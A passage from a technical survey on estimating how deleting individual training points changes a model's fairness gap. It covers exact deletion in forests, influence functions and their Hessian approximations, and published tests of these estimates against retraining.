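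Other results are less encouraging. Wu and colleagues compared features from several networks and found that the stand-in's leave-one-out scores were about as useful as random choice. In another test, they scored 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, kept those with positive scores, and used them to train a logistic regression to read digits from a different collection, USPS. Accuracy rose from 31.7% to 37.4% with the stand-in's scores and fell to 29.4% with scores from actual retraining, so the two sets of scores must have selected different points. Even similar accuracy would be only weak evidence of agreement, since two methods may find equally useful points without finding the same ones.

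The lender's two models show that a stand-in can agree with the original on every decision and still get an influence wrong. In a nearest-neighbour model, a training point also affects only the predictions for people who have it among their nearest neighbours. With $k = 5$, 48,000 training points and 10,000 people in the evaluation set, that is about one person per training point on average. Influences computed from such a model would be poor estimates of those in a neural network like the one Black and Fredrikson studied, in which removing one man from the training data changed 603 predictions.

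*Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) extends the stand-in to the steps before training. Its system, DataScope, tracks which original records produced each row of the final table, because one record may produce several rows and deleting it removes them all. DataScope scores records by their effect on accuracy or fairness, up to 10,000 times as fast as methods based on random sampling. These scores are Shapley values, so they don't directly give the effect of deleting one record from the full data.

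### Random forests built for deletion

A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions, such as whether savings are above 500, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A random forest averages many such trees. To choose the question at each node, the training procedure usually scores the possible splits by how well they separate the labels. One common score, the Gini index, is

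$$G = \sum_{b} \frac{|D_b|}{|D|}\left(1 - \sum_{y}\left(\frac{|D_{b,y}|}{|D_b|}\right)^2\right)$$

where $D$ contains the training points at the node, $D_b$ those that go down branch $b$, and $D_{b,y}$ those of them with label $y$. Lower is better, and zero means that each branch contains only one label.

Suppose ten borrowers reach a node in a decision tree, and six of them repaid. Splitting by savings puts all four defaulters and one repayer on one side, for a score of 0.16. Splitting by age separates three defaulters from everyone else, for a score of 0.171. The tree splits by savings because that score is lower. If we delete the defaulter whom the age split groups with the repayers, the age split scores 0 and the savings split scores 0.167. The tree now has to split by age, and everything below this node has to be rebuilt. LeafRefit, a faster method that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe, would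 give the wrong answer here because it assumes that deletions don't change the splits.

The score depends only on counts. Brophy and Lowd used this fact to design DaRE (data removal-enabled) forests, in which every node stores the counts for each split it considered and every leaf lists its training points. Deletion follows the point down each tree:

1. At each node, subtract the point from the counts and score the splits again.
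2. If the chosen split is still the best, move to the branch that contains the point.
3. If another split is now better, collect the remaining training points from the leaves below and rebuild that part of the tree.
4. If the point reaches its leaf without a rebuild, remove it from the list and update the leaf's prediction.

Two other design choices make rebuilding less common. Each node considers only a random sample of possible thresholds for each feature, and 5 to 25 are usually enough for good accuracy. Rebuilding takes the most computation near the top, where a node contains most of the data, so the top few levels can use completely random splits. These need replacing only if a deletion leaves one side empty.

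Brophy and Lowd compared deletion with full retraining on 14 datasets, including Adult. In forests without random top levels, deleting a randomly chosen point was on average 257 times as fast as retraining (geometric mean), with a range of 6 to 12,232 times across datasets. When they instead deleted whichever of 1,000 random points caused the most rebuilding, the average speed-up fell to 52 times. On Higgs, a physics dataset with 11 million examples, retraining took 1.3 hours and deletion took 0.283 seconds, in a forest with random top levels whose test error was 0.5% higher. At those speeds, deleting each of the 11 million points separately would take 36 days, plus the time to restore the forest and measure the gap after each deletion. Retraining for each point would take about 1,600 years. Because of the stored counts, the data and forest together needed 6 to 26 times as much memory as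 with an ordinary forest.

### What "exact" means for a random forest

Brophy and Lowd state that deletion gives "exactly the same model as retraining from scratch", but their formal definition is about probabilities. Write $A(Z)$ for the forest trained on the data $Z$ and $R$ for the deletion procedure. Deletion is exact if every possible forest is equally likely either way:

$$P\big(A(Z_{-i})\big) = P\big(R(A(Z), Z, i)\big)$$

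For example, suppose a node has four usable thresholds and samples two of them. A deletion makes one threshold unusable, and if that threshold was in the sample, the procedure draws a replacement. Each pair of the three remaining thresholds then has a 1/3 probability of being the sample, the same as if the node had sampled two of the three from the start. But the pair in this forest may differ from the one that retraining would draw.

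The change in the gap after one deletion is therefore random, and its average over many forests is the average influence, $\bar{D}_i$. A single change is probably less noisy than the difference in the gap between two independently trained forests, because deletion leaves most of the forest unchanged.

The proof allows for thresholds that a deletion makes unusable, but it seems to miss that a deletion can also create one. Take four people with feature values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. A usable threshold lies halfway between neighbouring values with different labels, so the choices are 1.5 and 3.5. Deleting the person with value 2 replaces 1.5 with a new threshold at 2. If the node samples one threshold, retraining picks 2 or 3.5 with equal probability. The deletion procedure keeps 3.5 if the node had sampled it, and otherwise replaces 1.5 with 2 or 3.5 with equal probability,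 so it ends with 3.5 three times out of four. The effect on a whole forest is probably small, and the problem doesn't arise for yes-or-no features, which have only one possible threshold.

### FairDebugger

Surve and Pradhan used DaRE forests to build FairDebugger, which searches for groups of training points whose removal makes a random forest fairer. In the published version, Surve and Pradhan (2025), in *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning*, renamed the system FUME and tested it on two more datasets. It scores a set $T$ by its group influence as a share of the original gap:

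$$\phi_T = \frac{F(\hat{\theta}_{-T}) - F(\hat{\theta})}{F(\hat{\theta})}$$

A score of −0.5 means that removing the set halves the gap.

The search considers only sets that an analyst can describe in a few conditions, such as "men with a bachelor's degree". It begins with single conditions and combines them step by step. It discards contradictory combinations and sets that are too small, and stops at a chosen number of conditions. It also stops adding conditions to a set if removing that set doesn't narrow the gap, or narrows it less than removing one of the sets it was built from. This last rule is a heuristic, so the search can miss a good set. On German Credit, it left about 2,300 sets to examine.

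For each dataset, the table gives the highest-ranked set among sets containing 5% to 15% of the training data. Stop-Question-Frisk records police stops in New York, ACS Income covers Californian workers, and MEPS is a survey of medical spending.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Set removed | Share of training data | Reduction in demographic parity gap | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Age | Overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% | 2 minutes |
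| Adult | Sex | Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 51.9% | 11 minutes |
| MEPS | Race | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 80.8% | 40 minutes |
| Stop-Question-Frisk | Race | Women | 6.5% | 100% | 88 minutes |
| ACS Income | Sex | Private-sector employees working overtime | 14.7% | 27.3% | 2.4 hours |

Accuracy usually changed by only a few percent. A simpler approach, removing everyone in the disadvantaged group who had an unfavourable label, did worse on the larger datasets. On Adult it narrowed the gap by 74.4%, but it removed 40% of the data and reduced accuracy by nearly 15%. On the police data it reversed the gap and made it eight times as large.

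The results depended heavily on the choice of gap. On Adult, the best set for equalized odds reduced that gap by 95.9%, while the best set for predictive parity reduced its gap by only 2.3%.

The largest reductions are probably too optimistic. The search picks the best of many sets using the same evaluation data on which it reports the result, so some of the chosen sets will have benefited from chance. The set sizes for German Credit imply 800 training points, which leaves about 200 people for evaluation, so a gap of 10 percentage points is only about eight decisions in the younger group. A second evaluation set would show how much of the reduction remains on new data. Some sets are also not sensible repairs. Removing all women from the police data closed the gap between racial groups, but few people would want to use a model trained only on stops of men.

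Surve and Pradhan also compared deletion with retraining on 1,000 random sets and 1,000 sets defined by conditions, all from German Credit. The two methods gave similar fairness gaps for most sets, but for sets containing 5% to 15% of the data, the estimated contribution could be off by up to 25%. Such differences can occur even when deletion is exact, because retraining draws a new random forest.

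### Why the shortcuts fail for neural networks

Each shortcut relies on a structure that ordinary neural networks lack. The squared error in linear regression gives equations that we can solve directly, and deleting a point removes one known term from them. A neural network's loss gives no such equations, and the trained network also depends on the starting parameters and the data order. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, a point affects only the predictions for people near it, and in a forest the deletion procedure has to check only one path per tree. A training step on one example can change every parameter in a neural network, and the network stores no counts from which to subtract the example.

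Exact deletion is possible if the developer designs the system for it. Brophy and Lowd describe methods that split the data into separate parts, train one network on each and combine their predictions. Deleting a point then requires retraining only the network that used it. With 20 equal parts, 50,000 retraining runs would take about nine days instead of the 174 needed at five minutes each. The combined system is less accurate, however, and it needs a lot of storage if the method saves intermediate versions of each network. The influence scores also apply to the combined system, so they can't explain the fairness gap of a single network already trained on all the data.

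The least-squares formula works for a network's last layer if that layer is a linear regression and the rest of the network stays fixed. But it doesn't account for anything the earlier layers learned from the deleted point. Feldman and Zhang had the same problem when they retrained only the last layer.

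## Estimating the influence with one trained model: influence functions

Logistic regression and neural networks have no formula that gives the exact parameters after a deletion, so an analyst who doesn't want to retrain has to estimate them. The best-known tool is the influence function, which is the rate at which a model quantity changes as one training point's weight changes slightly. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions to statistics in 1974. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to compute them for modern machine-learning models, using the loss on a test example as the quantity. Sattigeri and colleagues used a fairness gap instead.

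### From a small change in weight to a deletion

Give every training point $j$ a weight $w_j$ in the average loss:

$$\hat{\theta}(w) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\ell(z_j,\theta)$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary training. Setting $w_i$ to 0 deletes point $i$. Influence functions estimate the effect of this deletion by calculating how fast the parameters change when $w_i$ drops slightly below 1, and assuming that this rate stays the same until $w_i$ reaches 0.

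At a minimum the gradient of the weighted loss is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,\nabla\ell(z_j,\hat{\theta}(w)) = 0$$

This holds for any weights, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $w_i$ must also be zero. Changing $w_i$ affects the left side directly, through the term for point $i$, and indirectly, because the parameters move and every term changes with them. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of point $i$'s loss at $\hat{\theta}$, and $H$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Then, with all weights at 1,

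$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_i + H\,\frac{d\hat{\theta}}{dw_i} = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{d\hat{\theta}}{dw_i} = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$$

A deletion changes the weight by −1, which gives $\hat{\theta}_{-i} - \hat{\theta} \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i$. By the chain rule, the fairness gap changes by its own gradient times this movement:

$$D_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F(\hat{\theta})^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

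In logistic regression, $g_i$ is the prediction error $h_{\hat{\theta}}(x_i) - y_i$ times the features $x_i$, so points that the model fits badly tend to have more influence. Koh and Liang describe $H^{-1}$ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move easily in directions that those points hardly constrain. When they left $H^{-1}$ out of the calculation for a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, although many of them were harmful.

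For least squares, the estimated movement of the coefficients is the exact formula from the previous section without the division by $1-h_i$, so it is too small for every point with positive leverage. The lender's record of 10 had a leverage of 0.73, so the true movement is 3.7 times the estimate.

Sattigeri and colleagues print the formula without the factor $1/n$, although they define $H$ as the Hessian of the average loss. Omitting it doesn't change the ranking of the points, but with the 21,815 training points they took from Adult, each score would be 21,815 times too large as an estimate of $D_i$. Their score also has the opposite sign, because it measures the effect of raising a point's weight.

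At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training points add up to zero, and so do the estimates. The true $D_i$ need not, and in the lender's original data they add up to −0.25.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula depends on five conditions.

- Training has reached a minimum of the average loss, so the gradient there is zero.
- The Hessian has an inverse. It doesn't if the parameters can move in some direction without bending the loss at all.
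- The loss has second derivatives with respect to the parameters.
- The fairness gap has a first derivative with respect to the parameters.
- Deleting one point is a small enough change for a straight line to predict its effect.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets the first three conditions if the software runs until it converges. Neural networks often fail the first two. Sattigeri and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on Adult for 100 epochs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy, which need not be at a minimum. They cite earlier work showing that the approximation gets worse only gradually with distance from a point where the gradient is zero.

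### A smooth surrogate for the gap

The four fairness gaps fail the fourth condition for every model. They change in steps, so their derivative is zero wherever it exists, and the formula would give every training point an influence of zero.

The usual remedy is a smooth surrogate, which replaces decisions with predicted probabilities. For demographic parity, it compares the average probability in the two groups:

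$$\tilde{F}_{\text{DP}}(\theta) = \left|\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{x:\,S=1} h_\theta(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{x:\,S=0} h_\theta(x) \;\right|$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of people in the two groups of the evaluation set. For equalized odds, the surrogate is the sum of two such differences, one computed among people with label 1 and the other among people with label 0.

A training point's influence on the surrogate can have the opposite sign from its influence on the real gap. Suppose group A has two people with predicted probabilities of 0.49 and 0.90, and group B has two people at 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the real gap is 0.5 and the surrogate is 0.395. A deletion that changes group A's probabilities to 0.51 and 0.80 lowers the surrogate to 0.355 but raises the real gap to 1.

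A larger evaluation set reduces the effect of any one person crossing the threshold, but it doesn't make a training point's influence on the surrogate equal to its influence on the real gap. The real gap responds only to people very close to the threshold, while the surrogate also responds to people further away. In logistic regression, the surrogate's gradient weights a person with probability $q$ by $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and still 0.21 at 0.3 or 0.7. The surrogate contains no threshold, so its influence scores are the same for a lender who accepts people at 0.5 and one who accepts them only at 0.8. A steeper function centred on the threshold would follow the real gap more closely, but it would curve more, which would make a straight-line estimate less accurate. Sattigeri and colleagues advise care in choosing a surrogate, but they didn't compare each training point's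 influence on the surrogate with its influence on the real gap.

The absolute value causes a separate problem when the gap is zero or small. It has no derivative at zero, which Sattigeri and colleagues consider unimportant because a gap of exactly zero is rare. When the gap is small, the formula can get the direction of the change wrong. For example, if the signed difference is 0.01 and a deletion changes it by −0.03, the absolute gap rises from 0.01 to 0.02, but the formula gives a change of −0.03, which would make the gap negative. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the change $\Delta u$ in the signed difference $u$ and then computing $|u+\Delta u| - |u|$. For equalized odds, the analyst has to do this for each of the two differences.

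### An example with four training points

A small model shows how large the errors can be. It accepts an applicant with value $x$ with probability $\sigma(x-t)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the sigmoid function and $t = 4$ is the mean of the training values 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean minimises the average of $\frac{1}{2}(x_i-t)^2$, so $g_i = t - x_i$ and $H = 1$.

Group A's only applicant has the value 5 and group B's has the value 4. The surrogate gap is

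$$F(4) = \sigma(1) - \sigma(0) = 0.731 - 0.500 = 0.231$$

The slope of the gap at $t=4$ is $\sigma'(0) - \sigma'(1) = 0.0534$. The estimate for the 10 is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 0.0534 \times (4-10) = -0.080$$

Retraining without the 10 gives $t = 2$ and a gap of $0.953 - 0.881 = 0.072$. The true change is −0.159, about twice the estimate.

Part of the error is in the parameter. The formula moves $t$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$, but it actually moves by −2 because only three points are left. The leverage of each point is 1/4, and dividing −1.5 by $1 - 1/4$ gives exactly −2. With this correction, the estimate becomes −0.107. The remaining error comes from the curvature of $F$. As $t$ falls from 4 to 2, the slope rises from 0.053 to 0.092 and then drops to 0.060, so the slope at the starting point is too low for most of the way. Adding a second-derivative term doesn't help here because the estimate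 then overshoots to −0.288.

| Point removed | Estimate | With leverage correction | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.040 | +0.053 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.027 | +0.036 | +0.012 |
| 3 | +0.013 | +0.018 | +0.012 |
| 10 | −0.080 | −0.107 | −0.159 |

Both estimates correctly rank the 10 first, but they rank the 1 second, although removing it leaves the gap unchanged. Removing the 1 raises $t$ to 5, and the gap grows until $t$ reaches 4.5, then shrinks back to 0.231. For the 1, 2 and 3, the leverage correction makes the estimated gap less accurate, even though it makes the parameter exactly right.

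The remedy is to put the estimated parameters into the model and compute the gap directly. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) calls this a plug-in estimate, as opposed to a linearised one. For the 10, it gives −0.124 with the uncorrected parameter and the exact answer with the corrected one. A plug-in estimate also needs no derivative of the gap, so an analyst can use it with real decisions, without the surrogate.

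This example would look very different if the gap were measured on real decisions, with a threshold of 0.5. If group B's applicant is at 3.9 instead of 4, the model rejects that person before the deletion and accepts both applicants after it, so the real gap falls from 1 to 0. If the applicant is at 4.1, the model accepts both applicants before and after the deletion, so the real influence is zero. The surrogate's true change is −0.173 in the first case and −0.144 in the second.

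The straight-line approximation is much more accurate with more training points. If each of the four values appeared 1,000 times, deleting one of the 10s would change the surrogate gap by −0.0000802, and the uncorrected estimate would be within 0.2% of that. For a smooth, well-fitted model with far more points than parameters, the main doubt is therefore whether a point's influence on the surrogate gap resembles its influence on the real gap.

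### One linear solve for all the points

Computing $H^{-1}g_i$ separately for 48,000 training points would mean solving 48,000 systems of equations. The Hessian is symmetric, however, so the order of multiplication can change:

$$\nabla F^\top H^{-1} g_i = g_i^\top \left(H^{-1}\nabla F\right)$$

The bracket doesn't depend on $i$. The whole calculation is then:

1. Compute the gradient of the smooth gap, $\nabla F$, on the evaluation set.
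2. Solve $Hv = \nabla F$ for the vector $v$.
3. For each training point, compute $g_i$ and take $D_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,v^\top g_i$.

Step 3 needs one gradient and one dot product per point, about as much computation as a single pass of training. Koh and Liang used the same method for the loss on a test example, where each test example needs its own $v$. A fairness gap combines the whole evaluation set into one number, so it needs only one solve, even if the set contains 10,000 people. A different gap or evaluation set needs another solve. Sattigeri and colleagues needed less than two hours for ten repetitions on a tabular dataset, including training each network.

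The plug-in estimate gives up this saving. It needs the full parameter change for every deletion, and then new predictions for the evaluation set.

### Working with a Hessian that is too large to store

As with the matrix in least squares, computing the Hessian directly takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes $p^3$, which is little work for logistic regression on Adult. A network with 100 hidden units on the same data has about 10,900 parameters, so computing its Hessian takes about 5.7 trillion operations and inverting it takes about 1.3 trillion, which is still feasible. But Jordan's fastest CIFAR-10 network has 1.97 million parameters, and its Hessian alone would take up 15.5 terabytes at four bytes per number.

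Iterative methods avoid storing the Hessian by using only its products with vectors. The product $Hu$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $u$, and software can compute it for one example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. The conjugate gradient method solves $Hv = \nabla F$ by searching for the $v$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}v^\top Hv - v^\top\nabla F$. In exact arithmetic the method finishes within $p$ steps, and far fewer often give a good answer, but each step requires a pass through all the training data.

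The Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum:

$$H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \cdots$$

If $H$ were the single number 0.5, the terms would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, adding up to 2. If $H$ were 3, they would be 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, and the sum would not converge. An analyst therefore has to scale the loss down until the largest curvature in any direction is below 1. The sum then converges slowly in directions with little curvature. At a curvature of 0.001, it takes about 4,600 terms to reduce the error to 1%.

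The LiSSA algorithm speeds up the sum by estimating $H$ from one random example, or a small batch, at each step. For a logistic regression on MNIST's 55,000 training digits, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 single-example steps and got accurate results without using every digit. According to Zhu and Cangelosi's *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for deep networks.

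WoodFisher uses only first derivatives, because it replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix, the average of $g_j g_j^\top$ over the training points. When one such term is added to a matrix, a simple formula gives the new inverse, and the same algebra makes exact deletion possible in least squares. Sattigeri and colleagues use this to compute influence while storing only a few vectors of length $p$. They assume that consecutive training examples have similar gradients, which is doubtful when one person has label 1 and the next has label 0.

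The empirical Fisher matrix can also be on the wrong scale. In the four-point example it is $(9+4+1+36)/4 = 12.5$, while the Hessian is 1, so using it in place of the Hessian would shrink the estimate for the 10 from −0.080 to −0.006. This doesn't change the ranking when the model has a single parameter, but with several parameters the error can differ between directions and change the ranking. Sattigeri and colleagues try seven scaling factors between 0.01 and 10 and keep the one that gives the fairest model on the validation set.

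The researchers checked WoodFisher and the Neumann series against exact influence functions on an artificial dataset of 10,000 points with two features, using networks of one to three layers. Both methods agreed well with the exact scores. But the researchers had first rescaled the approximate scores to match the exact mean, so the test doesn't show that the sizes of the approximate scores were right. The test also involved no retraining.

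Lev and Wilson use a different Fisher matrix. They average over both possible labels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, instead of using only the gradient for the true label. In logistic regression, this gives the Hessian exactly. In a neural network, it leaves out a term that depends on the prediction errors and the second derivatives of the network's output, so the two matrices get closer as the network fits the training data better. Their matrix also never has negative curvature, and multiplying it by a vector takes about three evaluations of the model instead of four.

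In one test, on a network with 30,000 hidden units, Lev and Wilson estimated the effect of leaving out 6,000 training points from Adult at a time. The Hessian-based calculation produced invalid losses, while the Fisher-based one followed the trend of the test loss and took about half as long. On photographs of planes and cars, the two calculations ranked the same images as most influential, and no image's scores differed by more than 20% of the largest score.

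They also prove a bound on the error of the plug-in estimate for the demographic parity surrogate, which they present as the first theoretical analysis for a fairness measure. The bound shrinks as the training set grows and as the model fits its labels better. It requires a strongly convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that the gap has second derivatives, so it doesn't cover deletions that take the signed difference through zero.

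For large networks, Zhu and Cangelosi recommend EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its part of the matrix by combining two much smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models, but their proof assumes that the approximation has the correct directions of curvature and is wrong only about the amount of curvature along them.

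| Method | Work for one solve | Main storage | Source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | $np^2 + p^3$ | $p^2$ | Rounding |
| Conjugate gradients | $np$ per step | A few vectors of length $p$ | Stopping early |
| Neumann series with sampling | $p$ per sampled example | A few vectors of length $p$ | Stopping early, sampling noise |
| WoodFisher, as Sattigeri and colleagues use it | $p$ per training example | A few vectors of length $p$ | Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, similar-gradients assumption |
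| EK-FAC, layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs | $a^3 + b^3$ for the inversion | $a^2 + b^2$ | Two-matrix approximation, no links between layers |

### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a test digit that their logistic regression had misclassified. For the 500 training digits with the largest estimated influence on the test digit's loss, the estimates closely matched the changes in that loss after retraining. They also reported useful estimates for a small convolutional network, an image model with 2,600 parameters.

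In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether that success extended to other networks. They measured agreement mostly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Their smallest test used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also considerably lower for networks with eight layers.

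They then tested larger image networks. For each network, they took the test image with the highest loss, chose the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The table gives the Spearman correlations, with the networks roughly in order of depth.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
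|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates were generally worse for deeper networks, and weight decay did not always improve them. Correlations also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network. They were much weaker for training images lower in the influence ranking, perhaps partly because those images had similar scores.

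On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, both correlations that Basu and colleagues measured were below 0.15. The reference was also unreliable here. Training the same model for two more epochs without deleting anything changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of a single training image.

In these experiments, Basu and colleagues mostly "retrained" with a warm start, continuing from the trained parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran only 6% of the original number of steps. In a separate check, retraining from scratch gave similar correlations. A warm start should favour influence functions, which also start from the trained model, so low correlations with warm-start results are a bad sign for estimating $D_i$.

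In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, only the smallest network gave a significant correlation.

Epifano and colleagues mainly blame the way researchers check the estimates. When they continued training a network on MNIST after a deletion, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. No estimate based on the curvature around that minimum could predict where the model would end up. They also show two plots that both have a correlation of 0.85. In one, the estimates match the true changes in loss except for their scale, while in the other they deviate significantly. A good ranking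 therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how far the gap will move.

### What influence functions estimate in a neural network

Bae and colleagues accept that influence functions predict retraining poorly in neural networks, and they split the disagreement into five parts. The first is the difference between cold and warm starts. The second comes from damping, the small number $\lambda$ that analysts add to the diagonal of the matrix so that it has an inverse. Damping has the same effect as penalizing movement away from the trained parameters. The third arises because retraining usually continues past the point where the original training stopped, so some of the change is unrelated to the deleted example. Only the last two are approximation errors, one from using a linear approximation and the other from solving the equations imprecisely.

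For every kind of network they tested, the two approximation errors contributed less than the other three parts. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question, which they define as the proximal Bregman response function. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta^s$, it looks for parameters that make the loss on example $i$ larger while keeping everything else close to where it was:

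$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B_j\big(\theta,\theta^s\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z_i,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The Bregman divergence $B_j$ measures how far the prediction for example $j$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. For a squared-error loss with a factor of one half, it is half the squared change in the prediction. For the usual classification loss, minimising $B_j$ amounts to training on the trained model's predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

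Bae and colleagues deleted random training digits from MNIST and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three references. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
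| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, a correlation differs clearly from zero only if it is above about 0.44 or below about −0.44. In the first column, only −0.55 and 0.45 are beyond those thresholds, and they have opposite signs. The Spearman correlations for the same two networks were 0.01 and −0.07, so the estimates show no consistent agreement with retraining from scratch. The last column is strong evidence that the approximation errors are small. For penalised logistic regression on two medical datasets, all five parts were small, so the estimates do match retraining there.

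Bae and colleagues argue that the new reference is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and may even be better than retraining because it leaves out the effect of extra training. But the new reference is neither the fixed-run nor the average influence. A lender that asks how the gap would change if it retrained its network without one record needs the first column of the table. For that question, Bae and colleagues' defence amounts to accepting Basu and colleagues' main point.

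The estimate can fail when a model fits its training data perfectly, as the earlier two-parameter model did. Both losses and both gradients $g_i$ are zero in that model, so the estimated influence of each person is zero. But retraining from scratch without the second person changes the decision for a new applicant. Similarly, a network that has memorised its training data has near-zero gradients for almost every point, however much those points affected the trained network.

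Later work has largely adopted the proximal Bregman response as its reference. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which for common losses is the same as Lev and Wilson's Fisher matrix, and presents its scores as approximations to this response. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as exact for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how models work internally, reports that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the new version as a fix. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates for groups of points against the proximal Bregman response instead of the response to the reweighted training loss. A high score on such a test is evidence that the estimates approximate the proximal Bregman response well, but not that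 they predict the result of retraining.

### Rescaled influence functions

Even in logistic regression, influence functions can be far too small when the model has many parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trace this to the Hessian. The ordinary formula uses the curvature of the loss on all the training points, including the deleted one. Leaving that point out of the Hessian as well gives a single Newton step, the standard way of moving towards the minimum of a new loss. In logistic regression it multiplies the estimated parameter change by $1/(1-h_i)$, as in least squares, with the leverage

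$$h_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\hat{y}_i(1-\hat{y}_i)\; x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability for point $i$. Unlike in least squares, the corrected parameters are still only approximate.

Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 107 parameters and 48,000 points, the average leverage is 0.002 and the correction hardly matters. With 100 parameters and 200 points, the average is 0.5, so a typical estimate is about half of what it should be. If all the points have similar leverage, the ordinary estimates are too small by similar factors and their ranking stays much the same. This explains why influence functions underestimated the effects in earlier experiments but often ranked them well.

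Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on five classification tasks with images, sounds and emails, including one with 2,048 features and only 1,800 training points. They removed sets containing 0.1% to 5% of the data, retrained a logistic regression each time, and predicted the change by adding up the corrected effects of the individual points. The rescaled estimates were close to the true changes in nearly every case, while the ordinary estimates were typically too small. For pictures of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates also put the sets in the wrong order. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sound recordings.

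None of these tests measured fairness, but one of the outcomes was the total predicted probability over a group of test examples. The demographic parity surrogate compares two such totals, each divided by its group's size, so the results are encouraging for smooth gaps. The results are less informative about single deletions. The main one-point test added a mislabelled image to the training data and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that same image. The rescaled estimates again did much better.

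The correction removes an error in the straight-line estimate, but it doesn't resolve the objections about neural networks, because the disagreement that Bae and colleagues found comes mostly from differences in starting point, damping and training time. It also needs the leverage of every point, so one linear solve isn't enough. Computing these leverages takes little computation when the analyst can invert the Hessian directly, but not for a network with millions of parameters.

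For logistic regression on tabular data, an analyst can use the corrected parameters in a plug-in estimate and count real decisions, which avoids the surrogate, the kink and the curvature of the gap. On Adult with an evaluation set of 10,000 people, this takes about as much work as the exact calculation for least squares. It would finish in minutes, while retraining for every point would take 13 hours. The analyst could then check the estimates for the few dozen highest-ranked points by retraining without each of them, which would take less than a minute in total.

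## Following a point's effect through the training run of a neural network

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they can't account for how a neural network reached its final parameters. Several methods therefore use the training run. TracIn adds up a point's effects at a few saved checkpoints, while MAGIC differentiates through every training step.

### TracIn

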